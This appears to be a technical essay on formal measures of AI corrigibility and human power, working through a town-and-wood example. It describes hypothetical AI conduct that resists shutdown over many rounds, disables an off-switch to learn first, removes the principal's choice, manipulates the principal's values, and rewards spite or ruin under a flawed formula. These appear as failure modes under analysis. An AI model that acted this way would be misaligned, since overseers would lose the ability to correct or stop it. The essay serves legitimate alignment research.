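The four goals can illustrate the size of the incentive. In this example they have equal weights, and the AI can bring about any of the outcomes A to D or a fifth outcome, RUIN, which scores −1 under every goal. An AI that always obeys scores 1 in the first term. Its second term is 0.25, because v equals v′ a quarter of the time, so its power score is 0.75. An AI that obeys when order and goal differ, and chooses RUIN when they match, scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50 in the first term and −1 in the second. Its power score is 1.50, twice that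 of the obedient AI.

Changing the weights does not fix the flaw. For any weights in this example, the AI that chooses RUIN scores exactly twice as much as the obedient one, unless a single goal has all the weight and both score 0. With description lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, the scores are about 1.31 and 0.66. Making the subtracted term smaller does not reliably help. When it is halved, the AI that chooses RUIN scores 1.00 and the obedient one 0.88.

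### Two repairs

The obvious repair is to drop the subtracted term and maximise the average score alone:

power′(x) = E[v(d)].

The principal still acts on v while the AI's other information indicates v′, but no term rewards harm any more. In the example, the obedient AI scores 1 and the ruinous AI scores 0.50.

The other repair keeps a comparison but draws a third goal, v*, from Q. In the subtracted term, the principal acts on v′ while the AI reads v*. The order and the goal the AI reads are then unrelated in both terms, so the AI cannot tell from a mismatch which term it is in. This removes the incentive to ruin the world whenever the order and the goal match. The ruinous AI scores 0.56, and the obedient one 0.75.

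However, subtracting the scores of random goals can still reward spite. Suppose the AI can carry out any order in a way that lowers every other goal's score by 1. For example, if someone orders a clinic, the AI builds it and poisons the rest of the district. The principal who gave the order is as satisfied as before, but the random goals score much lower, so the measure shows an increase in power.

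| Conduct | Original formula | No subtraction | Third goal added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Obey, but choose RUIN when order and goal match | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Obey while harming every other goal | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

Harms mentioned a worry of this kind in 2024. An AI could gain by ensuring that a world suited to one simple goal is terrible by the standards of the others, but he was unsure how seriously to take it. He does not consider the third-goal repair a success, because it complicates the formula, keeps the minus sign, and does not seem to him to capture what people mean by power. In a footnote he adds that nobody can really cut the link between the principal's values and the AI's conduct. If one chooses a policy using a model without that link, nobody knows what the policy will do in a world that has it, so the AI would have to learn to disregard what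 it can see of the principal's values.

He concludes that it is best to discard the formalism "except to use as a cautionary tale", and the mistake is only part of his reason. He advises being extremely cautious about putting a minus sign in front of anything that stands for a person's values, and not trusting his mathematics. He had already warned in 2024 against training an AI on these formulas, which would take far too much computation to evaluate exactly. He thought it wiser to train on a careful collection of examples of corrigible behaviour. He still favours corrigibility as an AI's only goal.

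### What goes wrong without the minus sign

Dropping the subtracted term removes the incentives to ruin and to spite. It also removes the protection against DECIDE, whose score is now the weight on goal A, as it is under any other average. If the descriptions of B, C and D are each three bits longer than that of A, the AI takes over. A designer who uses the simpler formula therefore has to worry again about which language the goals are described in.

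The weights also determine how the AI handles an unclear order. Suppose the town tells the AI to use the land for "something for the children". People who want the school would say this 9 times in 10. People who want to keep the wood would say it 3 times in 10, because children play there. People who want the car park or the clinic would never say it. Under equal weights, the order is three times as likely to come from someone who wants the school as from someone who wants the wood, so the AI builds the school. If describing the wood goal takes 1 bit and describing the school goal takes 3, their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. Multiplying each weight by the chance of the order gives 0.15 for the wood and about 0.11 for the school. The AI then keeps the wood because that goal has the shorter description, even though the order is stronger evidence for the school.

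The AI would have the same leaning when the stakes were much larger. *Serious Flaws in CAST* warns that if gathering power first would let the AI serve most goals in Q better, an unclear instruction could lead it to gather power until the principal clarified. This is partly offset because the AI scores higher if the principal can express a goal precisely, which gives it a reason to offer them a good way to do so. But people often give vague orders because they haven't yet worked out what they want, and then no interface can get a precise goal from them.

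This fault comes from Q, and so does the next one, which concerns shutdown. In a single round, the fixed weights work rather well. Suppose the AI is almost certain that the principal wants it switched off. It still waits for the order, because once it is off it can't respond if the principal asks for something else. When the order comes, it complies. The AI leaves the decision with the principal because it does not act on its own estimate of what they want.

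Over many rounds, ignoring evidence in the same way works against shutdown. Harms considered adding up the principal's power over time, counting each moment equally. The principal's goal at each later moment is then drawn afresh from Q. Suppose there are ten days and the principal orders a shutdown on the first. If the AI obeys, it scores 1 for that day and 0 for the other nine. If it refuses and follows whatever orders come later, it scores 0 on the first day and perhaps 0.5 on average on each of the rest, for a total of 4.5, so it refuses.

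Even if the principal has explained that they will still want the AI off tomorrow, and the AI believes them, the calculation leaves out that belief. If it included the belief, obeying today would also satisfy the principal on the other nine days, and the total would be 10 against 0. The same calculation might also lead the AI to refuse to spend resources that some later principal, with goals drawn from Q, could want.

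Counting each moment equally makes this worse. It also means that if the first day's principal orders the AI to turn everything into paperclips, the AI never stops giving weight to that order, even if the principal takes it back on every later day. Harms tentatively suggested giving most of the weight to the present. In the ten-day example, the AI obeys the shutdown order if the first day has more than a third of the total weight. He suspected that caring only about the present might go too far, and left open how much weight the past and future should get. Giving more weight to the present makes the AI less likely to refuse a shutdown, but the AI still treats the principal's later goals as random draws from Q, whatever the principal has told it.

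## Learning the weights from the principal

Principals give evidence about their goals through their orders, choices and answers, but fixed weights don't reflect it. A designer can use this evidence by choosing initial weights and having the AI update them with Bayes' rule. For each goal, the AI multiplies the current weight by the probability that a principal with that goal would have done what the AI observed, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The principal's policy function gives those probabilities.

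Suppose the town in the four-outcome example asks for the outcome it wants 9 times in 10, and for each of the other three 1 time in 30. The weights start equal, and the town asks the AI to keep the old wood. The weight on goal A rises to 0.9, and the weights on B, C and D fall to 1/30 each. DECIDE now scores 0.9, LEAVE ALONE about 0.75 and OPEN 0.1, so the AI secures the wood and leaves the town no choice.

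This helps a town that meant what it asked, raising its chance of keeping the wood from 0.8 to 1. But one such request in ten comes from a town that wants something else. If that town wanted the car park, its chance of getting it falls from 0.8 to 0. The AI accepts this because the expected gain on goal A (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18) is much larger than the expected loss on goal B (0.8/30, or about 0.03).

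The AI needed only one request to take over. When the starting weights are equal, the weight on A after one request equals the probability that a town asks for what it wants, so the AI takes over whenever that probability exceeds 4/7. If towns asked correctly only half the time, the weight would be 0.5 and the AI would choose LEAVE ALONE. Learning fixes the main fault of equal weights, which led the AI to fell a wood that the town loved, but the AI leaves less for the town to decide as it understands the town better.

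### Weights that stop learning and weights that don't

A designer can learn the weights before deployment and then freeze them, or let the AI keep updating them. If the designer freezes them, the AI gains nothing by trying to influence the town's opinions, because nothing it does can change the weights. However, if voters elect a new council that wants a school, the weights will still favour the wood.

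An AI that updates its weights on the principal's possible goals can track a change in those goals, but updating can also give it a reason to cause one. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, discusses agents that hold a probability distribution over values and revise it as they learn more. Such an agent may have a motive to influence which values it comes to have.

Gathering evidence about a settled goal is harmless in this respect, because an AI that reasons correctly cannot expect honest evidence to shift its weights in a direction it chooses. Problems arise when the AI can change the goal itself, or can ask leading questions and treat the answers as neutral. If the AI's score depends on what the town will want later, OPEN scores one minus the future weight on goal A. An AI planning to cut down the wood could then raise its score from 0.75 to 1 by first persuading the town to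 stop caring about trees. Scoring everything by the town's present goal would remove that motive, but it would give the AI a reason to stop the town from changing its mind.

In Harms's measure of power, which subtracts the result of acting on a random goal, the incentive takes a stranger form. Replace the fixed Q with the AI's estimate of the principal's real goals, and suppose that estimate puts all its weight on one goal, v. The random goal v′ is then always v too, so the outcome d of acting on v and the outcome d′ of acting on v′ have the same distribution and

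localPower(x, v) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d)] = 0.

The principal's power is zero when its goal is certain, whether the AI serves it perfectly or sabotages it. An AI can therefore raise negative power to zero by making the principal want one thing for certain, and it can raise positive power further by making the principal's goals more random.

The four goals show both effects. An obedient AI that can bring about any outcome has a score equal to the probability that two randomly drawn goals differ. A contrary AI, which picks at random one of the three outcomes the town did not order, scores minus a third of that probability.

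| What the town actually wants | Power with obedient AI | Power with contrary AI |
|---|---|---|
| A for certain | 0 | 0 |
| A with probability 0.9, the others 1/30 each | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| All four equally likely | 0.75 | −0.25 |

An obedient AI serving a town that almost certainly wants the wood could quadruple its score by scrambling the town's wishes. Harms's fixed Q removes this incentive. He also proposes a separate penalty for shifting the principal's values, but considers it crude because it would discourage an AI from discussing the history of philosophy with a principal who wanted to learn, and from protecting the principal against manipulation by others.

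### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

Other researchers have used uncertainty about the principal's goal to make an AI accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but does not know exactly what that is. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human, U, may be positive or negative. It can act at once, bypassing the off-switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

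If the human is rational, they allow the action exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting then allows every good action and prevents every bad one, so it is never worse than acting. It is strictly better if the robot's belief gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. If the robot is certain of U's value, it has nothing to learn from the human, and waiting is optimal only if the human is rational.

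Suppose the action is to place the wood under permanent protection. This is worth 1 if the town wants the wood and −1 if it does not, and the AI's weight on the town wanting it is p, which is above a half. Acting at once is worth p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. If the town gives the right answer with probability q in either case, waiting is worth

pq − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q − 1.

The AI waits and asks the town only when q is greater than p, meaning that the town's answer is more likely to be right than the AI's own guess. With p at 0.9 and q at 0.8, acting is worth 0.8 and waiting 0.7, so the AI acts. If it learned enough to raise p to 0.99, the town would have to be right more than 99 times in 100 before the AI would ask.

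Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar trade-off when the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The value of waiting over the best alternative is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human lets the action proceed, π′ is how fast that probability rises as the action gets better, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Only the first term gives the robot a reason to wait, and it shrinks as the variance shrinks. In the paper's example, a car is driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what to do and the toddler does not, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off-switch.

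A designer cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In a version where the robot received a noisy signal of the human's preference, it was most useful when its uncertainty matched what correct updating would give. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops that assumption and proves that an AI may then have reason to disable its off-switch even when the human is perfectly rational. Suppose an AI has a ground survey and the town has a weather forecast, each equally likely to be good or bad. Starting construction is worth 4 if the forecast is good, whatever the survey shows. If the forecast is bad, starting construction is worth 1 with a good survey and −8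 with a bad one.

If the AI always asks, the town agrees when the forecast is good and refuses when it is bad, because the average of 1 and −8 is well below zero. The plan is then worth 2 on average. If the AI starts work without asking when the survey is good, and asks only when it is bad, the average is 2.25. The AI is certain about what the town values, so no change to the weights on goals would make it always ask. Letting the AI report the survey would help, but other remedies can backfire. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* shows that giving the human more information can make the AI less willing to wait. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* explains that this happens because waiting itself gives the human information.

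### Fully updated deference

An AI that defers only in order to learn has no reason to defer once it has learned all it can. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) describes an AI that is still uncertain. It thinks that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, each with equal probability. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer shouts and lunges for the off-switch, so the AI concludes that blue was wrong. Guessing between the other two would give it an even chance of being right. Letting itself be switched off may well serve its goal better, because people will then pursue what they really want.

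But the AI can also refuse to shut down, find out what people want, and then act on it, which is better than either guessing or shutting down. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist now, while it is still uncertain. In the game Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had studied, the human's decision is the only source of information, but they note that with other sources a robot might disable the switch, learn, and then decide. In the example of protecting the wood, with p at 0.9 and a town that answers correctly 95 times in 100, waiting is worth 0.85. If the AI could disable the switch and learn the truth from the town's archives, that would be worth 0.9.

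Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, replied that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designer had given every better goal a probability of zero. If the true goal were missing but the AI learned one that gave people 99.9 per cent of the value they would have had under the true goal, he argued, they would probably still do much better than on their own. He also argued that continuing to observe is itself an action, which the AI should announce unless it is guaranteed to be harmless, because the human might object to it.

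Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He believes that any learning rule people currently know how to state would by then have settled on an average far from human values. He added that a perfect rule would produce an AI that does the right thing, but even that AI would not let people switch it off or edit the rule.

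Russell's reply is about whether the outcome would be good, and it is strong if the list of goals is broad enough. Yudkowsky's point about corrigibility still holds in the four-outcome example, even when the AI has correctly learned what the town wants. With all the weight on A, DECIDE scores 1 and LEAVE ALONE scores 0.8, so the AI still removes the town's choice.

Some recent designs don't rely on uncertainty to make an AI defer. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an AI five separate objectives, ranked by weight. The top one scores 1 for waiting for the human and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off, and its weight is large enough that no possible gain from the task can outweigh it. The AI therefore waits no matter how sure it is of the principal's goal. The proof that people benefit on average assumes that the human switches the AI off whenever its plan looks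 worse than shutdown, and that shutdown does no harm on average. The drawback is that such an AI would also wait for the toddler.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which an AI learns a human's preferences from messages that each include a shutdown instruction. It argues that uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient, and that a safe agent must also be able to leave some options unranked and to treat some considerations as outweighing any amount of others.

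### Goals missing from the AI's list

Russell's condition, that the designer has not ruled out the true goal, is easy to break by accident. Suppose the AI's list contains goals A, C and D but not B, and earlier evidence has given A a weight of 0.8. The town wants a car park, which is goal B, and asks for one. A town with any of the three listed goals would make that request 1 time in 30, so the request does not change the weights. The AI keeps choosing DECIDE and protecting the wood, however often the town asks.

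Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this kind of error in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). In their model, a human gives a robot an order at each step, and the robot decides whether to follow it. The human's preferences are weights on features of each action. The human sometimes orders the wrong action, more often when little is at stake. The robot estimates the preferences from the orders and takes the action that is best under that estimate.

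They prove that if the robot's model is right and the human is fallible, the best such robot outperforms one that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying. The best robot always obeys if and only if the human is rational. It obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, when the human was more error-prone, the robot learned more slowly but gained more from its independence in the long run.

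In simulations, robots whose models of people's goals included extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they should have been, but still did better than if they had simply followed orders. Robots whose models lacked relevant features were less obedient than they should have been, and sometimes did worse than if they had simply followed orders. For instance, a robot that assumes people want either as much sugar as possible or as little as possible will never follow a request for one spoonful out of a possible two, because no goal on its list makes that the best choice.

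The starting weights also affect whether a robot obeys. A robot that ignores them and picks whichever preferences best explain the orders will obey a first order as long as some goal on its list would justify it and the designer limits how strong the estimated preferences can be. If the robot instead combines the orders with starting weights, it may refuse even the first one. Ignoring the starting weights also makes the robot's choices independent of how error-prone it assumes the human to be, as long as the errors follow the assumed pattern.

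Milli and colleagues used this to build a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless, and for each one it works out whether it would have obeyed if that order were its only evidence. If it would often have disobeyed, its list of features is probably incomplete, so it goes on obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better when features were missing and no worse when none were. The AI with no goal B could use a similar test, since a town with any of its three listed goals would ask for a car park three times in a row only once in 27,000 tries. The test detects only gaps that affect the orders, and it assumes that the human's mistakes are roughly the kind the designer expects.

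### What behaviour cannot reveal

Even perfect knowledge of the principal's behaviour would not determine their goals. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) suppose that an AI knows what a person would do in every situation. To explain that behaviour, the AI needs both a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns rewards into actions and contains all the person's biases. The planner has the same role as the principal's policy function. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so observation alone cannot rule out any goal.

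The usual answer to a problem like this is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the person wants nothing and just behaves as they do. Another is that the person is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what they do. A third is that the person always picks the worst option and hates doing everything they do. Once the behaviour is described, each explanation takes only a few more lines to state.

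They also show that for any sensible explanation, there is another of about the same length with the opposite goals and the opposite planner. Suppose a town has defended its wood for a century. It may want the wood and be fairly good at getting what it wants, or it may want the wood gone and be very bad at getting what it wants. If an AI gave the two explanations equal weight, every course of action would score exactly zero, because any gain for one goal would be an equal loss for the other.

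The proof needs a reasonable description language, since one can always contrive a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. The further claim that the explanation people would recognise as sensible is much longer than the absurd ones is a conjecture based on informal arguments. One is that a sensible explanation has to specify every human bias precisely. It would have to include, for example, how irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, an effect that seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

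Present methods of learning from people work on many well-defined tasks, but the designer must add assumptions that no observation can supply, such as that people tend to pursue what they want. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. But judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and individuals, and people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Learned weights therefore still reflect the designer's choices, which are harder to see than in a list of equal weights.

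### Relevance and unusual goals

Suppose a survey of 100 similar towns finds that 90 want to keep their wood and 10 want a car park, and a designer uses those proportions as fixed weights. DECIDE scores 0.9 and LEAVE ALONE 0.8. If the AI runs in all 100 towns, DECIDE gives 90 of them what they want, while LEAVE ALONE would satisfy 80 on average. DECIDE makes success certain for the 90 towns but leaves the other ten with no chance, when they would have had a good one under LEAVE ALONE. The AI has made no mistake, because an average allows gains for some towns to outweigh losses for others.

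Weights taken from human data will tend to have this effect. They give little weight to trivial distinctions, such as those between ninety-nine ways of counting bricks, and they help protect woods that people love. They also give little weight to whatever few people want or write about. Heitzig and Potham suggest drawing the possible goals from a large language model and weighting them equally, which avoids part of this loss. An unusual goal then counts as much as any other on the list, but a goal the model leaves out doesn't count at all.

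A designer can also mix the two kinds of weights, giving a share s to the learned weights and the rest to equal weights. In the four-outcome example, goal A then gets a weight of only 1/4 + 3s/4 even if it is certain that the town wants the wood. If s is 0.4, that weight is 0.55, and the AI chooses LEAVE ALONE. It makes the same choice after one request for the wood. After one request for the car park, it chooses OPEN, which gives the town the car park for certain. With no evidence either way, it still chooses OPEN and fells the wood.

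Learned weights and equal weights each lead the AI to the wrong choice here when used alone, so mixing them is an improvement. But the right proportions depend on how capable the town is. If the town succeeded 7 times in 10 instead of 8, an AI with the same mixture and the same certainty would score DECIDE at 0.55 and LEAVE ALONE at 0.49, and so take over.

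## Protecting every goal instead of an average

Whatever weights a designer chooses, an average lets gains on some goals offset losses on others. A designer could instead rule out such tradeoffs. The simplest rule that does this is non-obstruction, which forbids the AI from lowering the principal's attainable utility for any goal in the set S.

The rule has no weights, but choosing S has much the same effect as choosing weights. A goal outside S effectively has zero weight, while any single goal inside S is enough to rule out a course of action. In the four-outcome example, OPEN therefore passes if goal A is dropped from S, and DECIDE passes if S contains only goal A.

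Non-obstruction amounts to requiring that the average not fall under any goal distribution on S, because a loss on one goal lowers the average when nearly all the weight is on that goal. The rule protects against choosing the wrong weights by considering every possible set of weights, including sets that nobody believes. For example, it rejects OPEN because the average falls when goal A gets more than about 0.48 of the weight and the other goals split the rest equally.

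The rule also does not rank the courses of action that pass. An AI that does nothing always passes. When S is {B, C, D}, both LEAVE ALONE and OPEN pass, so a designer who wants the AI to be useful needs another rule to choose between them. If that rule is an average, the designer must again choose weights for the goals, but the choice matters less because no remaining course of action makes any goal in S worse off.

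### Objections to forbidding every loss

Suppose one course of action raises the principal's score by 1 on a single goal and changes nothing else, while another lowers it by 1 on a single goal and raises it by 10 on each of a hundred others. Non-obstruction permits the first and forbids the second, and critics think it unwise to build an AI with that preference. Defenders accept that the condition allows only improvements that hurt no goal and that people should want more from an AI, but they regard it as a minimum that an AI that broadly increased people's power would easily meet. One critic suggested maximising the average over a well-chosen S, but later conceded that this looks nothing like corrigibility. The four-outcome example supports this concession, since maximising an average can favour DECIDE.

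A more serious objection is that the condition protects a goal even if the baseline satisfies it only by accident. Suppose that without the AI, a hurried council will sign a contract for a car park this month, whatever the town wants. With the AI off, attainable utility is then 1 for goal B and 0 for the other three. Suppose the AI could persuade the council to wait a year, which would give the town a 99% chance of getting whatever it wanted. Attainable utility would rise from 0 to 0.99 for goals A, C and D but fall from 1 to 0.99 for goal B, so the condition forbids the AI to suggest waiting. Even if the AI knows that most towns would regret signing, it can only do nothing or help in ways that leave the contract in place.

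Defenders doubt that people would end up with the same narrow result whatever they wanted. They also say that the baseline should be an ordinary earlier state of affairs, not the world just before someone switches the AI on. Suppose companies release a series of systems that push people to click on advertisements, and each leaves people slightly less able to pursue most goals. A weak but well-meaning AI released after them would easily pass when compared with the damaged world, though people would still be much worse off than before the first system.

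Critics reply that an undisturbed world is hard to define, since even without AI, people might become very powerful and make narrow, permanent choices. A modest baseline also lets the AI stand by while somebody else builds a harmful system, as long as people still do better than the baseline. Neither side fully solves this problem, because the present world is a poor standard when it is already going wrong, and any other standard requires the designer to decide which world people were entitled to expect.

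The condition can also forbid the AI from sharing useful information. Suppose a town has not yet worked out whether it wants its wood for walkers or for birds. Its present plan scores 1 for walkers and 0.4 for birds. The AI knows of another plan that scores 0.99 for walkers and 0.9 for birds. If the AI mentions it, the undecided town will sensibly adopt it. But if the town would have turned out to care about walkers, it loses 0.01 by switching, so the condition requires the AI not to mention the plan.

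One proposed repair is to compare the AI with what the principal could achieve alone if they knew everything the AI knows. Hiding information would then gain the AI nothing. However, an AI that helps the principal a great deal might still fail this test, because a principal with all of the AI's knowledge could do very well without it.

Both sides of the argument accepted a simpler repair, a small margin. Under one version, the principal must keep at least 98 per cent of the attainable utility they would have had with the AI off, for every goal in S. The AI may then mention the better plan for the wood and ask the council to wait a year. OPEN still fails, because it cuts the score on goal A from 0.8 to 0, below the required 0.784.

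Nobody has given a rule for setting the margin. The critic who agreed to a margin thought that the difference between a hundredth and a thousandth of a per cent would hardly matter, but that a margin of 80 per cent would be a sign of something strange. A percentage also depends on where a goal's zero point lies, which doesn't affect comparisons of averages. If the principal would score −50 with the AI off, 98 per cent of that is −49, so the margin would require an improvement. Small losses can also add up: if each new AI may take away 2 per cent of what the previous one left the principal, 35 of them in a row can take away more than half.

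### Letting the principal object

OPEN fails because the AI fells the wood without giving the town a say. In a fourth course of action, ASK, the AI announces its plan to fell the wood and goes ahead unless the town stops it. A town that wants the wood stops the AI and keeps its 0.8 chance, while a town with any other goal lets the AI continue and is certain to get what it wants. ASK passes non-obstruction for all four goals in S, and its average under equal weights is 0.95, compared with 0.75 for OPEN.

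ASK works only if the town notices the plan, objects when it should, and finds that the AI obeys. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, turn requirements like these into a definition. They study an AI that a human may ask to shut down, and call it shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience.** If the human asks for a shutdown, the AI shuts down, along with any other systems it has created.
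- **Vigilance.** The AI ensures that the human asks for a shutdown whenever, given what the human can observe, letting it continue would be worse than stopping it.
- **Caution.** Shutting the AI down would leave the human, on average, at or above a neutral level of utility, which they set at 0.

Caution closes a loophole. An AI could otherwise make itself indispensable, so that a vigilant human would never want to stop it.

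Carey and Everitt prove that an AI that meets all three conditions leaves the human at or above the neutral level on average. When continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks for a shutdown and an obedient AI complies. Otherwise, the human does at least as well as under a shutdown. Overall, the human therefore does at least as well as if the AI always shut down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down is no worse than neutral on average.

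They treat non-obstruction as a formal account of human control, and they prove that a shutdown instructable AI both benefits the human and preserves their control. Running the argument for one goal at a time shows the connection. The neutral level for each goal in S is set at what the principal would get with the AI off. If the three conditions would hold whichever of those goals the principal had, then the principal does at least as well with the AI on as with it off, for every goal in S.

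For ASK, the neutral level for goal A is 0.8. If a town that wants the wood fails to object 1 time in 10, its score falls to 0.72 and ASK no longer passes, even with the 98 per cent margin. To stay within the margin, the town has to object at least 98 times in 100. Objecting too often does less harm, because a town that wants the school and stops the AI by mistake scores 0, the same as it would have scored without the AI. Carey and Everitt's definition likewise lets a vigilant human ask for more shutdowns than necessary.

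The result may look better than it is, because vigilance is demanding. The AI has to secure it for every goal in S, which will be hardest for the goals whose holders are least able to see how the AI's plan would harm them. Vigilance also requires constant supervision, which Carey and Everitt acknowledge is sometimes impractical. And an AI that keeps people vigilant about shutdown can still manipulate them about other things. In Carey and Everitt's example, an AI cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human would let it continue because the benefit outweighs the harm.

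They also define a weaker property, shutdown alignment, which requires only that the AI shut down when it should, whether or not anyone asks. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates its user into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. The chatbot therefore stops whenever the user would be better off if it did. But if a user saw through the manipulation and honestly asked it to stop, it would carry on.

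### Worst cases and regret

A designer could do without a baseline by choosing the course with the best worst case. In the four-outcome example, this rule leaves the original three courses tied, because each scores 0 on at least one goal.

If the AI may choose at random, the rule does give an answer, which is to toss a coin between OPEN and DECIDE. This gives every goal a score of 0.5, and no other lottery has a better worst case. Any chance of choosing LEAVE ALONE makes the worst case worse. The result is unwelcome because, although the rule sounds cautious, it has the AI fell the wood half the time and take the decision away from the town the other half.

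Worst-case rules are also fragile when the list of goals is long. If the designer adds one goal that no course of action can achieve, every course has a worst case of 0 and the rule cannot rank them. Adding that goal would not change the ranking under an average.

One can avoid that particular failure by measuring regret, the gap between what a policy achieves and the best that any policy could achieve for the same goal. An appendix to Turner's thesis scales the gap so that it always lies between 0 and 1:

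proportional regret = (best − achieved) / (best − worst).

"Best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest scores any policy could get on the goal. If every policy gets the same score, the regret counts as 0. Dividing by the range keeps proportional regret the same when the unit or zero point changes.

Turner then proves that no policy can do well on every goal if the set of possible goals is broad. If the set contains both a goal and its reverse, and the agent's choices make a difference to that goal, then every policy has a proportional regret of at least 1/2 on one of the two. This is because reversing a goal swaps its best and worst outcomes, so a policy's regrets on the two goals add up to 1. For example, a policy with a regret of 0.3 on the goal has a regret of 0.7 on the reverse. The condition holds whenever the set contains every way of assigning rewards between two limits to the states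 of the world, and the agent has a real choice to make.

The theorem covers policies that don't depend on which goal is correct. A policy that lets the principal influence the outcome can do better. For example, ASK has no regret on three of the four goals. Its regret on goal A is 0.2, because DECIDE would have secured the wood for certain.

Turner calculates how much it helps to be able to correct an agent later. Suppose a supervisor can switch the agent to any other policy after t steps, and the agent stays within k steps of its starting point until then. Its regret is then at most 1 − γ^(t+k) for every possible goal, where γ is the discount rate. If γ is 0.99, t is 10 and k is 5, this bound is about 0.14. It passes 1/2 when t + k reaches 69, so slow correction helps much less than quick correction. Turner calls the assumption about the supervisor optimistic because an agent may act to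 avoid correction.

Even this much correction does not help when the agent must make an irreversible choice early. If some goals favour one branch and others favour the alternative, regret is at its maximum for some goal whichever branch the agent takes. This is true even if one branch leaves far more options open, so a worst-case rule gives the agent no reason to prefer that branch.

Turner also proves that a policy's worst average regret over all possible goal distributions equals its worst regret on any single goal. A designer who replaces the weights on goals with a worst-case rule is in effect planning for the least favourable distribution. Turner concludes that worst-case regret is too restrictive when some choices are irreversible, and abandons it.

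### Empowerment

Empowerment seems to need neither weights nor a set S. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined it in 2005 as

empowerment = the maximum of I(action; outcome),

where I is the number of bits that someone who sees only the outcome would learn, on average, about which action the person took. The maximum is over all the probabilities with which the person might choose each action.

In the four-outcome example, suppose that under LEAVE ALONE a town that fails to get A ends up with B, and a town that fails to get B ends up with A. The table compares empowerment with the equal-weight average and with Heitzig and Potham's power formula, which uses their exponent ζ = 2.

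| | Equal-weight average | Empowerment (bits) | Heitzig and Potham's power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAVE ALONE | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| OPEN | 0.75 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| DECIDE | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

All three favour felling the wood. Empowerment does have something like weights, the probabilities of the actions, but the formula sets them to the values that maximise the person's measured influence. Under OPEN, these are one third each for B, C and D, and the score does not account for the possibility that a town wanted A.

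Heitzig and Potham (2026) prove a closer connection between empowerment and their power measure, which counts every goal equally. If every final outcome is a goal, the exponent ζ is 1 and the person makes no mistakes, the power measure is never lower than empowerment. If the world also has no chance events, the two are equal. The relation fails once people make mistakes, because empowerment doesn't measure whether someone knows how to use their influence.

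Empowerment is hard to compute, so researchers who want to build assistants based on it approximate it. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, describe two approximations. Du and colleagues (2020) used the variance of the states a person would reach by acting at random, and Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to assist humans without inferring rewards*, estimated empowerment from learned representations of states.

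Each approximation can introduce its own bias. Maximising variance, for example, favours options that are far apart. Someone equally likely to end up at either of two places 10 kilometres apart has a variance of 25 square kilometres, while someone equally likely to end up at any of ten places spread evenly along a single kilometre has a variance of about 0.1. An assistant maximising variance would therefore prefer a person to have the two distant options rather than the ten close ones.

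An assistant can increase a person's empowerment without guessing what they want. But promising that this will make people better off on average requires a distribution over what they might want.

### Measuring human power without guessing goals

In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham include goals in their measure but do not let the AI guess which goal a person actually has. They give corrigibility as the reason. Because goals might change at any time, the AI treats each person's goal as drawn anew from a list of equally likely goals.

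Let X be the sum, over a person's possible goals, of their chance of attaining each goal raised to the power ζ. The person's power is log₂ X, as in the formula at the start. To combine several people, the 2025 paper gives the AI a reward of

−(the sum over people of X^(−ξ))^η,

with ξ = 1 and η slightly above 1. This protects the people with the fewest options. Leave η aside and suppose that two people can each choose between two certain outcomes. The reward is −(1/2 + 1/2) = −1. If the AI takes one option from the first person and gives the second a million, the reward is slightly below −1. No gain to the second person can make up for taking away the first person's last choice.

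The measure protects people in this way, but it does the reverse with goals. Under one axiom in the 2026 paper, a person's power increases when ability moves from a goal they are less likely to attain to one they are more likely to attain. Suppose a town can attain either A or B with probability 0.8. If the AI raises the probability for A to 1 and lowers it for B to 0.6, X rises from 1.28 to 1.36, even though someone who wanted B is worse off.

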